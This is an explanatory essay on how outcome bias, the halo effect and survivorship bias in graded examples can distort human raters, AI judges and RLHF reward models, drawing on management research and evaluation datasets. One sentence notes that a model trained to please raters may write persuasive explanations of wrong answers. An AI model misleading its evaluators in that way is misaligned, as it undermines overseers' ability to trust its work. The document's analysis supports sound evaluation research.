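# Outcome bias and survivorship bias in the examples used to train evaluators of AI

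## How people and models are taught to grade AI output from examples

Companies that build AI systems continually need *evaluators* to judge whether one chatbot answer is better than another, first to find out how good the system is and then to train it further. An evaluator may be a person, often a contractor, or another model. Evaluators learn part of the job from *exemplars*, which are worked examples of good or bad work that carry a grade or a recorded result.

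Suppose a new rater is learning to grade answers to programming questions from ten examples. An expert marked each one excellent, and the code later worked when the person who had asked the question ran it. All ten happen to be long and confident in tone, with neatly commented code. The rater then opens an eleventh answer with the same features. It deserves top marks if it shares whatever made the ten good, but the rater cannot tell what that was, because sound reasoning, length and a confident tone went together in every example. One or two of the ten may have worked by luck, if the code had a fault that the user's input never triggered. The trainer also left out any similar answers that failed.

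*Quality* here means how good the work was, given what its maker could know at the time. The *result* is what happened afterwards. *Visible correlates* are easily seen features, such as length and tone, that accompany success in the examples but are not themselves quality. Do evaluators learn to recognise quality from examples like these, or do they learn to reward luck and visible correlates? Critics who draw on research into business cases hold that selected successes teach the wrong lessons. Defenders hold that past results are usable evidence of quality. A third camp holds that trainers can repair the examples by hiding results and adding failures.

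### From a grade to a training signal

A grade affects far more than the answer it was given to, because developers train models on it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, describe it in three stages. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A *reward model*, which scores outputs, learns to predict those choices. Developers then fine-tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, trace the modern procedure to a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, whose raters judged several outputs for each prompt. Most later projects ask raters to choose between two.

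The second stage rests on a simple formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y to a rival y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two outputs have equal scores, a rater has a 50% probability of choosing either one. A one-point lead raises the probability of choosing the higher-scoring output to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. In the third stage, a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

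This formula includes only the rater's choice. If a rater picked the longer of two answers because the exemplars had all been long, training fits the reward model to that choice exactly as it would to a choice made for a good reason. With enough such choices, the reward model scores longer answers higher, and the language model learns to write them.

A language model can also do the rater's job. Such an *AI judge* reads the responses and grades them, and developers use the grades to test other models or to label more training data.

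### Where the examples come in

Human evaluators see examples in written guidelines, qualification tests, hidden items with a known grade, and calibration meetings. AI judges are given examples in their prompts, and reward models are trained on paired examples.

The longest published set of guidelines is probably Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), at 182 pages. It is for people who rate web search results, so it applies only partly to chatbots, although the September 2025 edition added examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions*, 2025). Google tells raters to base their ratings on the instructions and examples, not their own opinions. The examples cover every grade rather than only the best, with about fourteen pages for "Lowest" and about six for "Highest".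 However, a very positive reputation is one of the things that can earn a page the top grade, so Google is in effect instructing raters to count past success towards quality.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its guidelines include a good worked example, in which a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The second names England but gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the first, even though it has more errors, because the user wanted to know the winner. The example teaches that the seriousness of errors matters more than their number. The guidelines also say that length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, though it can break a tie, and they generally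 favour answers with readable formatting.

Dsouza and Kovatchev gave 33 graduate students a one-hour training session and asked them to rate "quality", which they deliberately left undefined. The examples in the session touched on helpfulness, harmlessness and invented facts, and the students must have drawn much of their definition of quality from them. When two students rated the same response from 1 to 5, they gave the same number 36% of the time and differed by one point another 36% of the time. Nobody ran the task without the examples, so their effect is unknown.

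Qualification tests use graded examples to select raters. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutoring systems, gave candidates ten items with answers fixed in advance. In the first stage, five were well-formed science questions and five had factual errors, ambiguous wording or unrealistic difficulty, and candidates had to sort at least eight correctly. In a later stage, with workers recruited online, 24 of 33 passed. *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, chose its outside raters from 70 applicants partly by how closely their grades matched a gold standard. Such a test admits people who agree with whoever wrote the key. If the key gives credit for a visible feature that correlates with quality, raters who also give credit for that feature are more likely to pass.

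Hidden items screen raters in the same way during the work itself. The simplest ones check attention. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a prompt might ask for a school science essay, and only one of the responses would be an essay, while the others dealt with a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Raters had to pass at least 85% of these checks before a batch of work could leave the training phase. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues for subtler items that look like ordinary tasks but have a near-certain answer. A reward model was used to select them, by taking the pairs for which its predicted preference was furthest from 50%. A trial with 90 raters compared accuracy on the remaining questions between people who got every hidden item right and people who missed at least one. The gap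 was wider with these items than with crude ones such as "Please select the first option". This is decent evidence that the items catch inattention, but weaker evidence about skill, because the method deliberately leaves out close calls.

Calibration aligns raters' judgments before the main task. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), graduate students who judged insights drawn from data charts went through a pilot sequence together and discussed the scoring criteria until they interpreted them the same way. *ESC-Skills* (2026), a paper on emotional-support conversations, used five practice items with reference scores, and *PLLuM* required a calibration round on 100 gold-labelled samples.

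Such efforts can raise agreement. *MENLO* (2025), a study of whether model responses sound native in 47 language varieties, began with a pilot in which even the researchers could not agree reliably on tone. They then revised the prompts, the guidelines and the rating tool. Across the five pilot languages, the share of paired ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84%, though in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. Because several things changed at once, the gain cannot be attributed to the examples alone. Agreement is also only a partial proxy for quality, because raters can learn to make the same mistake.

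AI judges can receive graded examples directly in the prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this on a large scale. Human annotators first label a set of response pairs. For each new pair, the system finds similar pairs in the human set and adds them, with their labels, to the judge's prompt. Several language models vote on the label, and the winning labels train a reward model. The system then finds pairs that the reward model judged wrongly or with low confidence, and retrieves up to eight similar pairs for each, so that the next round concentrates on the model's weak spots. A later stage filters tens of millions more pairs without human involvement. The final reward models learned from 26 million pairs, and the human labels influenced far more of these than the annotators read.

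Each training pair contains a winner and a loser, but including the loser solves the problem of seeing only successes only if it is a *matched failure*, an example that resembles a success in its visible features but failed or was poor work. If every winner is long and every loser is short, an evaluator learns to favor length just as it would from long winners alone.

Developers also choose which pairs to keep. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people graded each pair of responses on a scale from one being "much better" to the other being "much better". The team kept the three grades that agreed most and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues object to this common practice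 because the discarded items may be the genuinely complex ones.

Much of the training of raters happens inside contracting firms, where even the customer cannot see it. NVIDIA bought its grades from two such firms. Raters at Scale AI tended to call one response clearly better, while raters at Translated, who did the multilingual part, clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues could only guess that Scale AI had trained its raters, "explicitly or implicitly", to give strong verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in merit. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for such work in 2025. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, public datasets typically hold the prompts, the responses and the choices, often with timestamps, but usually don't record what a rater had seen before or how long the rater had been working.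 Outsiders therefore cannot check whether raters trained only on successes grade differently from raters who have also studied failures.

### Two kinds of past success

An expert graded the ten answers in the opening case highly, and good results followed. High grades and good results don't always go together, because luck can make a careful answer fail or a careless one work.

In most of the training described above, success means a high grade. Nobody waits to learn what became of the user who followed the advice. Results matter more in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the final answer or run the tests. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, distinguish two ways to train a reward model for such problems. An outcome-level model learns to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer. If c is 1 for a correct ending and 0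 for a wrong one, and p is the model's predicted probability of a correct ending, training minimises

−[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)].

When a solution is graded only by its final answer, its individual steps aren't labeled. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, so the solution counts as a full success. A process-level reward model scores each step and could mark that one wrong. But having people label the steps is expensive, so a popular shortcut estimates a step's worth from how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer. Steps are then judged by the final answer again. Zhong and colleagues cite work that found this shortcut worse at identifying wrong steps than a language model acting as judge.

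The possible errors depend on whether success means a high grade or a good result. Survivorship bias can arise in either case, since a trainer can collect only top-graded answers as easily as only working programs. Outcome bias requires a known result, so a rater who studies an example with only a grade cannot commit it directly. The rater may still inherit it if the expert who gave the grade already knew the result.

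### Four biases

Suppose an AI assistant advises a shopkeeper to update the till's software without making a backup, and the risk of losing data, given everything known that day, is one in fifty.

*Outcome bias* is rating the same decision higher after a good result than after a bad one, when the result adds no relevant information. For example, two raters might grade the same advice about an update, with the same risk. One hears that the update went smoothly and gives the advice four out of five. The other hears that it wiped the sales records and gives it two. But some results do reveal quality. A rater who lowers a program's grade because a bug in it caused a crash has made no mistake.

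*Hindsight bias* is overestimating, once a result is known, how foreseeable it was. The second rater forgets that the loss was a one-in-fifty event and insists that anyone could have seen it coming. This error about probability can lead to outcome bias, which is an error in the grade, because advice looks worse when the loss looks predictable. But a rater can also accept that the loss was a fluke and still mark the advice down for it.

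The *halo effect* occurs when one salient impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. Knowing that an output succeeded can create such an impression, but the effect also appears when there is no outcome to know about, as in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The study included some responses that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, although the instructions had told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

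*Survivorship bias* is drawing conclusions from cases that passed a selection without seeing the ones that were eliminated. Suppose a trainer starts with 80 confident answers and 20 hesitant ones, and one in ten of each kind is excellent. The trainer keeps the ten excellent answers as examples, eight of them confident and two hesitant. A rater who sees only these may well conclude that confidence is a sign of excellence, even though confident answers were no more likely to be excellent than hesitant ones.

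In the other three cases, evaluators misjudge something they can see. Here, the rater may have judged all ten answers correctly, and the error comes from which answers were available. Survivorship bias therefore doesn't require a psychological error, and it can mislead a reward model as easily as a person.

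## The view that studying selected successes teaches the wrong lessons

The best-developed criticism of learning from success comes from people who study companies. Popular management books typically look for what successful firms have in common and recommend it to everyone else. Critics object that people who know a firm is succeeding describe it more favorably, so their descriptions are already influenced by the result the book is trying to explain. They also object that many firms that did the same things and failed have disappeared from view. Either problem can produce bad advice, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

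### Descriptions that already contain the result

Phil Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, starts with the computer maker Dell. In February 2005, *Fortune* ranked it first among the world's most admired companies. Two years later its results were slumping, its founder had removed the chief executive, and commentators were blaming complacency, hubris and a bad culture. Rosenzweig, then a strategy professor at IMD, thinks complacency fits the facts badly. Dell's managers had known since the late 1990s that their lead wouldn't last, and they had expanded into storage, printers and televisions, where their fast manufacturing process might help. Critics could have called them complacent if they had stayed put, and the press would have called them arrogant if they had moved into software and failed.

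On this account, the cause is the halo effect. Leadership, culture and customer focus are hard to observe or even define, but profits are easy to look up, so people infer those qualities from the profits. When the network equipment maker Cisco was briefly the world's largest company in March 2000, experts credited visionary leadership and unparalleled attention to customers. Less than a year later, after the share price had collapsed, the same experts were blaming an arrogant leader and neglect of customers, according to the American Management Association's *Blinded by the Halo Effect* (2019). Rosenzweig maintains that Cisco itself had hardly changed.

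If that is right, a common kind of research cannot work. Suppose a researcher reads press articles about successful firms, interviews their managers, and finds that these firms had strong cultures. Strong cultures may produce profits, or people may call a culture strong when profits are high. Reading more articles doesn't show which is true, because every article is skewed the same way. Rosenzweig distinguishes noise, meaning random errors that tend to cancel out in a large sample, from bias, which pushes every observation in the same direction and remains however much data is collected.

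The classic evidence is an experiment that the organisational researcher Barry Staw published in 1975. Sixty undergraduates worked in groups for 30 minutes on a "Financial Puzzle Task", in which they projected sales and earnings from financial data. Staw then told some groups, at random, that they had "done quite well" and others that they had "not done too well". Members of the groups told they had done well rated their group as more cohesive, better at communicating and more open to change than members of the other groups did, although the groups had done about equally well. Moody (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias*, adds that Staw gave another 60 students a description of a group at work. These students had not taken part in the task, but their ratings varied with the supposed result in the same way.

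McElroy (1979), in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, objects that the groups had existed for only half an hour, so their members had little to go on except the feedback. McElroy also notes that Staw measured some of the qualities with a single question. However, when McElroy and two colleagues repeated the study with groups that had a history together, the feedback still biased the ratings, and the shared history did not weaken the effect.

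Moody pooled 28 studies of this kind, with 4,013 participants. On average, ratings after good news were 0.65 standard deviations higher than ratings after bad news. If ratings follow a bell curve, the typical rater who heard good news gave a higher mark than about 74% of those who heard bad news. The gap was 0.98 standard deviations when raters gave general evaluations, but 0.52 when they reported whether or how often they had seen particular behaviours. It was clear whether raters heard the news before or after they observed the work. All of these were laboratory studies with undergraduates, so the numbers may not hold for experienced managers or professional raters, though the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

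The students may have been reasonable. They didn't know the feedback was arbitrary, and if groups that communicate well usually do better, news of a good result is some evidence of good communication. But Rosenzweig's argument doesn't depend on the raters being irrational. A researcher who collects such ratings to find out whether communication improves performance will mostly be measuring the raters' existing belief that it does.

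### The failures that disappear

The organisational theorist Jerker Denrell argued in 2003 that advice drawn from successful firms can be wrong even if nobody's judgment is biased and every description of every firm is accurate. Krakovsky (2004) reports that the idea came to Denrell in a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent, carried on after early failures and won support from sceptics. It struck Denrell that a person would need the same traits to fail spectacularly. Someone who gives up early on a bad idea, or can't persuade anyone to fund it, loses much less money.

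The argument is that studying only the survivors makes risky strategies look more profitable than they are. Suppose 100 firms bet everything on one product and another 100 spread their money over several. The cautious firms all earn about 5% a year. Half of the bold firms earn 25% and the other half lose 15%, so they also average 5%. The losing firms then close. An observer who arrives later finds 50 bold firms earning 25% and 100 cautious ones earning 5%, and concludes that boldness multiplies profits by five. Boldness made profits vary more without changing the average, but the observer misses this because the firms that lost money are gone.

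When a strategy fails, firms either close or abandon it, so information about it becomes scarce. Companies promote managers whose gambles paid off and push out those whose gambles didn't, so an ambitious junior manager who copies the people at the top may be learning to take reckless gambles. Some people also ignore failures deliberately. When Denrell asked experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures, they said they hadn't, because they were interested in success.

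Statisticians can partly correct for missing data, but Denrell thinks the language people use is a more insidious problem. Even when people know as much about a failed firm as about a successful one, they tend to call a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. An author who tracks down failures may therefore find only descriptions already biased by the halo effect.

This argument shows that a risky practice can look better than it is, but not that any particular piece of advice is wrong. Denrell, for example, counters the common recommendation to focus on a single core business by pointing to Kodak and Xerox, which were focused and did badly for long periods. Two hand-picked failures are enough to refute the claim that focus always works, but they are little evidence of how often it does. Denrell concedes that studying failures won't by itself reveal what causes success,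 because company data are noisy and chance plays a large part.

In *Good Night, and Good Luck*, Liu and De Rond (2016) searched six leading management journals and found the word "luck" in only about 2% of articles. They also cite studies suggesting that people recognise bad luck behind a failure more readily than good luck behind a success. If so, successes are more likely than failures to teach the wrong lessons, because readers are less likely to allow for luck.

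### What became of the praised firms

Three of the best-known management books show to what extent better methods can repair these faults. For *In Search of Excellence* (1982), Tom Peters and Robert Waterman of the consultancy McKinsey chose 43 excellent American companies and used archives, press accounts and interviews to identify eight practices the companies shared. They did not compare them with unsuccessful firms. In *Built to Last* (1994), Jim Collins and Jerry Porras recognized this problem, joking that a study of successful companies might find that they all have buildings. They paired each of 18 "visionary" companies with a respectable but less outstanding one of similar age in the same industry, such as Boeing with McDonnell Douglas. For *Good to Great* (2001), Collins searched 1,435 large companies and found 11 whose shares had tracked the market for fifteen years and then far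 outperformed it for another fifteen. He paired each of these with a comparison company too.

Comparison firms address part of the selection problem but not the halo effect, because the descriptions of both firms in a pair still came largely from the business press and from managers looking back. Rosenzweig exempts some of the *Good to Great* data, such as turnover among top managers and share ownership by the board, which are matters of public record. But the best-known findings, such as humble leadership and a "culture of discipline", are qualities people often attribute to a firm when it is doing well.

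Rosenzweig also followed the praised firms for five years after the first two studies ended. Only a third of the 43 excellent companies grew faster than the stock market. Of the 35 with usable profit figures, 5 became more profitable and 30 became less profitable. More than half of the 18 visionary companies returned less than the market. Profitability rose at 5 of them, fell at 11 and stayed the same at 1.

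These are poor results for books that promised lasting success, but they are weaker evidence about the practices themselves. Firms chosen at a peak usually decline afterwards, because their success was partly luck. Rosenzweig accepts that some decline was to be expected and bases his argument on how fast and widespread it was. However, the article gives no five-year figures for the comparison companies. If the visionary firms declined but still outperformed those companies, Collins and Porras may have found something useful. Rosenzweig grants that strong values and attention to customers probably help many companies much of the time, but he objects to presenting them as the explanation for success.

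The article gives no later figures for the eleven *Good to Great* companies. The year after the article was published, one of the eleven, the electronics retailer Circuit City, filed for bankruptcy, and the US government took control of another, the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Critics often mention these two, but judging the book by its two worst cases also selects companies by their results, this time for failure rather than success.

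It is hard to choose examples for teaching without looking at their results. In *Rosenzweig's The Halo Effect*, the blogger Jason Collins (2016) reviewed Rosenzweig's book-length version of the argument. He liked most of it but thought the ending slipped into the storytelling Rosenzweig had attacked. The book closes with three model managers who think in probabilities. One is Robert Rubin, the former US Treasury Secretary, whose support for the 1995 rescue of Mexico Rosenzweig treats as a good decision. Collins objects that this verdict rests on how the rescue turned out. The same doubt applies to the Dell story, since Rosenzweig also judged Dell's expansion after the fact, though more kindly than the press did.

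### How a case reaches the classroom

Business schools teach much of their material through cases, which are written accounts of decisions at real companies. Instructors usually pick a case because it illustrates an idea in the course. A professor or research assistant writes the case, often using interviews and internal figures that only the company can supply. The company can refuse to help, and Harvard Business School publishes such a case only after the company approves it. Companies have more reason to agree when they are proud of the decision. Writers also tend to start work after the decision, when they or the managers they interview already know the result.

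The critics therefore count case studies among the biased sources. McKinsey Quarterly's *The halo effect, and other managerial delusions* lists them with press articles and retrospective interviews as material that the halo effect routinely undermines. Researchers also draw on case studies, as Collins and Porras did when gathering evidence for *Built to Last*.

Teachers who use cases can fairly reply that many cases stop at the moment of decision. Students read about a manager facing a choice, decide what they would do, and defend it against classmates who disagree. The instructor says what happened only at the end, often by handing out a short sequel. Some teachers also disguise the facts. In one well-known case, students decide whether a motor racing team should compete on a cold day after a series of engine failures. The figures come from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart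 after a launch in cold weather in 1986, and students normally learn this only after they have decided. Defenders add that cases are there to train people to argue and to make decisions with incomplete information, so it doesn't matter much that a collection of cases is a poor sample from which to infer the causes of success.

Hiding the ending stops students from grading the decision by its result, unless the company is so famous that they already know what happened. But the writer or the managers knew the ending, and that knowledge can affect which warnings and signs of good leadership the case includes, and therefore what students can discuss. The claim that cases train discussion is fair, but students surely also take away beliefs about what good companies do. Rosenzweig's article reports no test of how strongly cases shape those beliefs, so the criticism of case teaching is based on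 how people produce cases, not on any measured harm to students.

### How far the critique applies to exemplars for AI evaluators

An exemplar for an AI evaluator is much like a case study. Someone picked it, someone knew how it had turned out, and a learner has to draw a general lesson from it. But some parts of the critique apply to exemplars much better than others.

The halo argument applies most directly to the comments that accompany exemplars. Suppose a set of guidelines shows a program that passed its tests and calls it "clear, well organised and careful". If the person who wrote the comment already knew it had passed, the description may be no more reliable than the praise for Cisco's leadership in early 2000. Rosenzweig recommends asking what one would think of a company's culture without knowing how well it was performing. A trainer could similarly have someone write the comment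 before running the program.

Raters of AI output have an advantage over readers of business books, who can't inspect Dell's culture. A rater can look at a program and check whether it is well organised. Moody found less bias in reports of particular behaviours than in general evaluations, which suggests that concrete questions would help, such as whether an answer gives the right date. They wouldn't remove the bias, since the gap for particular behaviours was still about half a standard deviation. But most of the raters in Moody's data were working from memory, often of a video, and people who can reread the text might do better.

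Many rating forms ask for separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and clarity, and the critics' warning applies to them almost unchanged. Jason Collins mentions a *Fortune* poll in which Apple came first on all nine attributes, from social responsibility to long-term investment value. Summarising Rosenzweig, he says that people who answer nine questions often just give their general impression nine times. The economist John Kay similarly observes that hotel guests who find their room too small also tend to find the staff surly and the breakfast disappointing. Hosking and colleagues found the same effect in ratings of chatbot answers, where raters also marked irrelevant responses as less factual. Several high scores on an exemplar may therefore reflect a single overall impression.

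Many training sets for AI evaluators include poor work as well as good, so the complaint about missing failures applies less to them. In this respect they resemble *Built to Last* more than *In Search of Excellence*, but they may also share the weakness of *Built to Last*. If the person who explained why one program was better already knew which of the two had passed, including the failed program improves the sample but doesn't make the explanation more reliable.

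When trainers do show only the best outputs, Denrell's argument about risk applies. Imagine 200 answers to users asking why their program crashes. Half commit to a single cause. Fifty of these are right and score five out of five, and fifty are wrong and score one. The other hundred answers list several possible causes with a way to check each, and all score three. If a trainer collects only the answers that scored five, all fifty exemplars will name a single cause, and a rater who can't tell whether a diagnosis is correct may learn to reward answers for committing to one. Neither the base rate nor a halo effect explains this mistake, because the two styles were equally common and both averaged three.

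The remedy is much easier in AI than in business, though. A bankrupt company's records are lost, but the fifty wrong diagnoses are probably still on a developer's disk, so a trainer who chose to leave them out can still include them.

Rosenzweig's point about noise and bias matters more for AI than for management books because the datasets are so much larger. *Built to Last* drew on more than 3,000 documents, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* on 26 million preference pairs. If the people who labeled the original pairs shared a taste for some visible feature, copying their preferences onto millions of new pairs would enlarge the dataset without reducing its bias.

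The analogy is weakest on competition. Kmart improved its purchasing and stock management during the 1990s but still went bankrupt in 2002, because Wal-Mart and Target had improved faster. Rosenzweig concludes that no formula can guarantee success in business, since a firm's results depend on what its rivals do. A program that sorts a list correctly still does so when other programs improve, so there can be reliable rules for judging it. Pairwise comparison brings back some of the problem, because a good answer loses whenever the other answer is slightly better. An evaluator who treats every losing answer as bad will learn to penalise features that did no harm, much as an observer might have concluded from Kmart's bankruptcy that its new stock system was a mistake.

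The strength of the critique also depends on how quickly and how often a result can be tested. Jim Collins needed thirty years of share prices to identify each great company, and each of those histories happened only once. A developer can run a program on a thousand new inputs in an afternoon, or ask a model the same question a hundred times and count how often the answer is right. Luck then largely averages out, and the result is a fairly good guide to quality, as long as the tests cover the faults that matter. The critique is therefore much weaker for code and mathematics. It still largely applies to an AI system's plan for entering a new market, because the result may take years to arrive and will depend partly on what competitors do. A trainer who looks for what the successful plans have in common faces much the same problem as Peters and Waterman did in their 1982 study of successful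 companies.

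## The view that past success is usable evidence of quality

People who defend learning from results can accept that luck matters. A surgeon's patient survival rates and a program's test record both depend partly on luck, but most people would still rather see them than hear a stranger's opinion of how the work looked. On this view, results contain information that an evaluator can't get by inspecting the work, and a trainer who discards results to avoid bias loses that information.

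### What a result adds to inspection

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) shows that people judge decisions too much by their results, but it also explains when judging by results is right. The explanation starts from what the judge and the decision maker each know. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The people judging this decision know these figures, and they know that the physician had no others. Whether the man lives or dies therefore gives them no evidence about the quality of the decision, because the risk was 8% either way.

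Suppose a hospital reviewer knows only that a surgeon operated and the patient died. The surgeon may have seen warning signs that were not recorded in the file. Patients die more often when such signs are present, so the death is a reason to suspect there were some. Here the result is indirect evidence about what the surgeon knew.

Judging by results therefore requires, first, that the judge lack information the decision maker had. Results are most useful when the judge has little else to go on, especially when decision makers have a motive to mislead the judge about what they knew. Baron and Hershey also allow results to be used to learn the odds for similar decisions in future. Someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually learns what share of them is red, but would learn nothing about that share if they already knew the deck was ordinary and put each card back. This second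 use needs a series of similar decisions and can't justify a verdict on a single one.

The first condition often holds for evaluators of AI. A rater who reads a 300-line program rarely works out what every line does, so a failed test can reveal a bug that was already in the code. The point about motive may apply too, since a model trained to please raters may write a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer, and a failed test is harder to explain away. But if a rater already knows that updating without a backup carried a one-in-fifty risk of losing data, they learn nothing more about the quality of the advice to do so from hearing that the data survived.

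Courts face the same question. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, discusses a case in which a police officer shot an unarmed driver who, according to the officer, had reached into his coat as if for a weapon. In 1988 most of the judges on a US appeals court held that the driver's lack of a weapon was irrelevant, because the officer couldn't have known about it when he fired. The dissenters replied that it could help a jury decide what movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. The essay accepts that hindsight bias and outcome bias are dangers but concludes that courts should consider such evidence more often.

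It uses Bayes' rule to show how much a result should count:

odds of a bad decision after the result = odds before × P(result | bad decision) / P(result | good decision).

Suppose a quarter of an AI assistant's plans for software updates are careless. Careless plans lose data 20% of the time and careful ones 2% of the time. If a rater who can't tell them apart learns that one plan lost data, the odds that it was careless rise tenfold, from 1:3 to 10:3, which raises the probability from 25% to 77%. If the rater instead learns that the plan lost no data, the probability falls only to 21%. Most careless plans also succeed, so a single success is poor evidence that a plan was careful, even though results can be good evidence overall.

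Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to the question of when it is justified to judge a decision by its results. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, describes them as criticising earlier research for failing to establish that judging by results is a bias. He objects that their case rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that careless plans lose data, this plan lost data, and so this plan was careless. He is right that a rater shouldn't conclude from the loss that the plan was careless, but the loss should still make the rater more suspicious. If one plan in a hundred is careless, and careless plans lose data ten times as often as careful ones, a loss raises the chance that the plan was careless from 1% to about 9%.

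### When successes alone are enough

Critics complain that a collection of successes leaves out the failures. That isn't always fatal. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, derive the condition under which someone can learn from successes alone. Write s for success and f for some feature, such as a confident tone. The feature predicts success if

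P(s | f) > P(s | not f).

Bayes' theorem turns this into

P(f | s) P(s) / P(f) > P(not f | s) P(s) / P(not f).

The overall success rate, P(s), is on both sides and cancels. Since P(not f) is 1 − P(f), and P(not f | s) is 1 − P(f | s), the rest simplifies to

P(f | s) > P(f).

So a feature predicts success if it is commoner among successes than in the whole population. The learner doesn't have to examine any failures, or even know how common success is. (In their main text, Lifchits and colleagues say that the reader needs the base rate of success, but their derivation shows that it is the base rate of the feature.)

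In the earlier case of 80 confident and 20 hesitant answers, eight of the ten excellent answers were confident, the same share as in the whole set, so confidence didn't predict excellence. It would have if the trainer had started with 50 of each kind, because eight of the 50 confident answers (16%) would have been excellent, compared with two of the 50 hesitant ones (4%). A rater who sees only the ten examples can't tell these situations apart without knowing the base rate of confident answers in the whole set.

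The trainer must also choose fairly among the successes. If excellent answers were evenly split between confident and hesitant, and the trainer happened to like confident ones, the eight in ten would reflect the trainer's taste. Lifchits and colleagues imagine a population with 17 successes, only six of which share a feature that is associated with failure in the population as a whole. A story about five of those successes includes four that have the feature. Small samples can also mislead by chance. Even a fair draw of ten from a large, evenly split pool would include eight or more confident answers about 5% of the time.

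Readers of business books usually have neither a fair sample nor the base rate. A reader needs to know how many founders are dropouts to judge a claim that college dropouts make better company founders, and even the dropout rate for students in general depends on the definition of a dropout and on the college. An article that Lifchits and colleagues found in a quick search reported that 57% of students hadn't finished after six years but only 33% had dropped out entirely. The dropout rate was 43% at community colleges and 2% at Harvard.

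AI developers usually still have the answers they left out of the examples, so they can draw successes at random and count how often any feature occurs in the full set of answers. They could then tell raters, for example, that half of all answers sound as confident as the one shown. Without that information, a rater has to guess the base rate from experience.

Even when both requirements hold, they support only a prediction. Longer answers may succeed more often because careful people tend to write more. A rater who rewards length will then be right more often than wrong, but will overrate bad answers that people have padded.

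### A judge trained on citations

If past results hold general lessons, an evaluator trained on them should be able to predict new results. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with research papers. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations.

The study used 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to 2024 to build 720,341 pairs, each matching two papers from the same subfield and about the same time. The more-cited paper had to lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. Physics supplied 83% of the pairs. Every pair includes a less successful paper, so the study tests learning from results in general rather than from successes alone.

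The model, called Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of both papers. It makes eight attempts at each pair, each time writing out its reasoning and then choosing a paper. An attempt earns 1 if it picks the more-cited paper and 0 if it doesn't. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, makes attempts that score above the average for the eight more likely and those that score below it less likely. Training rewards whatever reasoning leads to the right choice, without specifying what good research looks like.

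The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The table gives accuracy before and after training for two sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese open model, and also includes four further tests.

| Test | Pairs | Smaller model (4B) | Larger model (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
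| Peer-review scores | 611 | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |

Tong and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the order reversed, and gave credit only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The smallest model they trained improved from 5.3% to 61.9%. Its low initial score suggests that it mostly chose by position or gave no usable answer, so some of the improvement may come from answering consistently rather than from better judgment. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test with no special training, so the larger Scientific Judge was about level with a strong general model.

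The 2025 papers matter most for the defence because a model can't have picked up their reputations from its original training text, as it may have done with older papers. On 194 pairs published from September to December 2025, after the release of both Qwen3 models, training on past results still raised the larger model's accuracy at predicting the newer ones from 69.6% to 81.4%.

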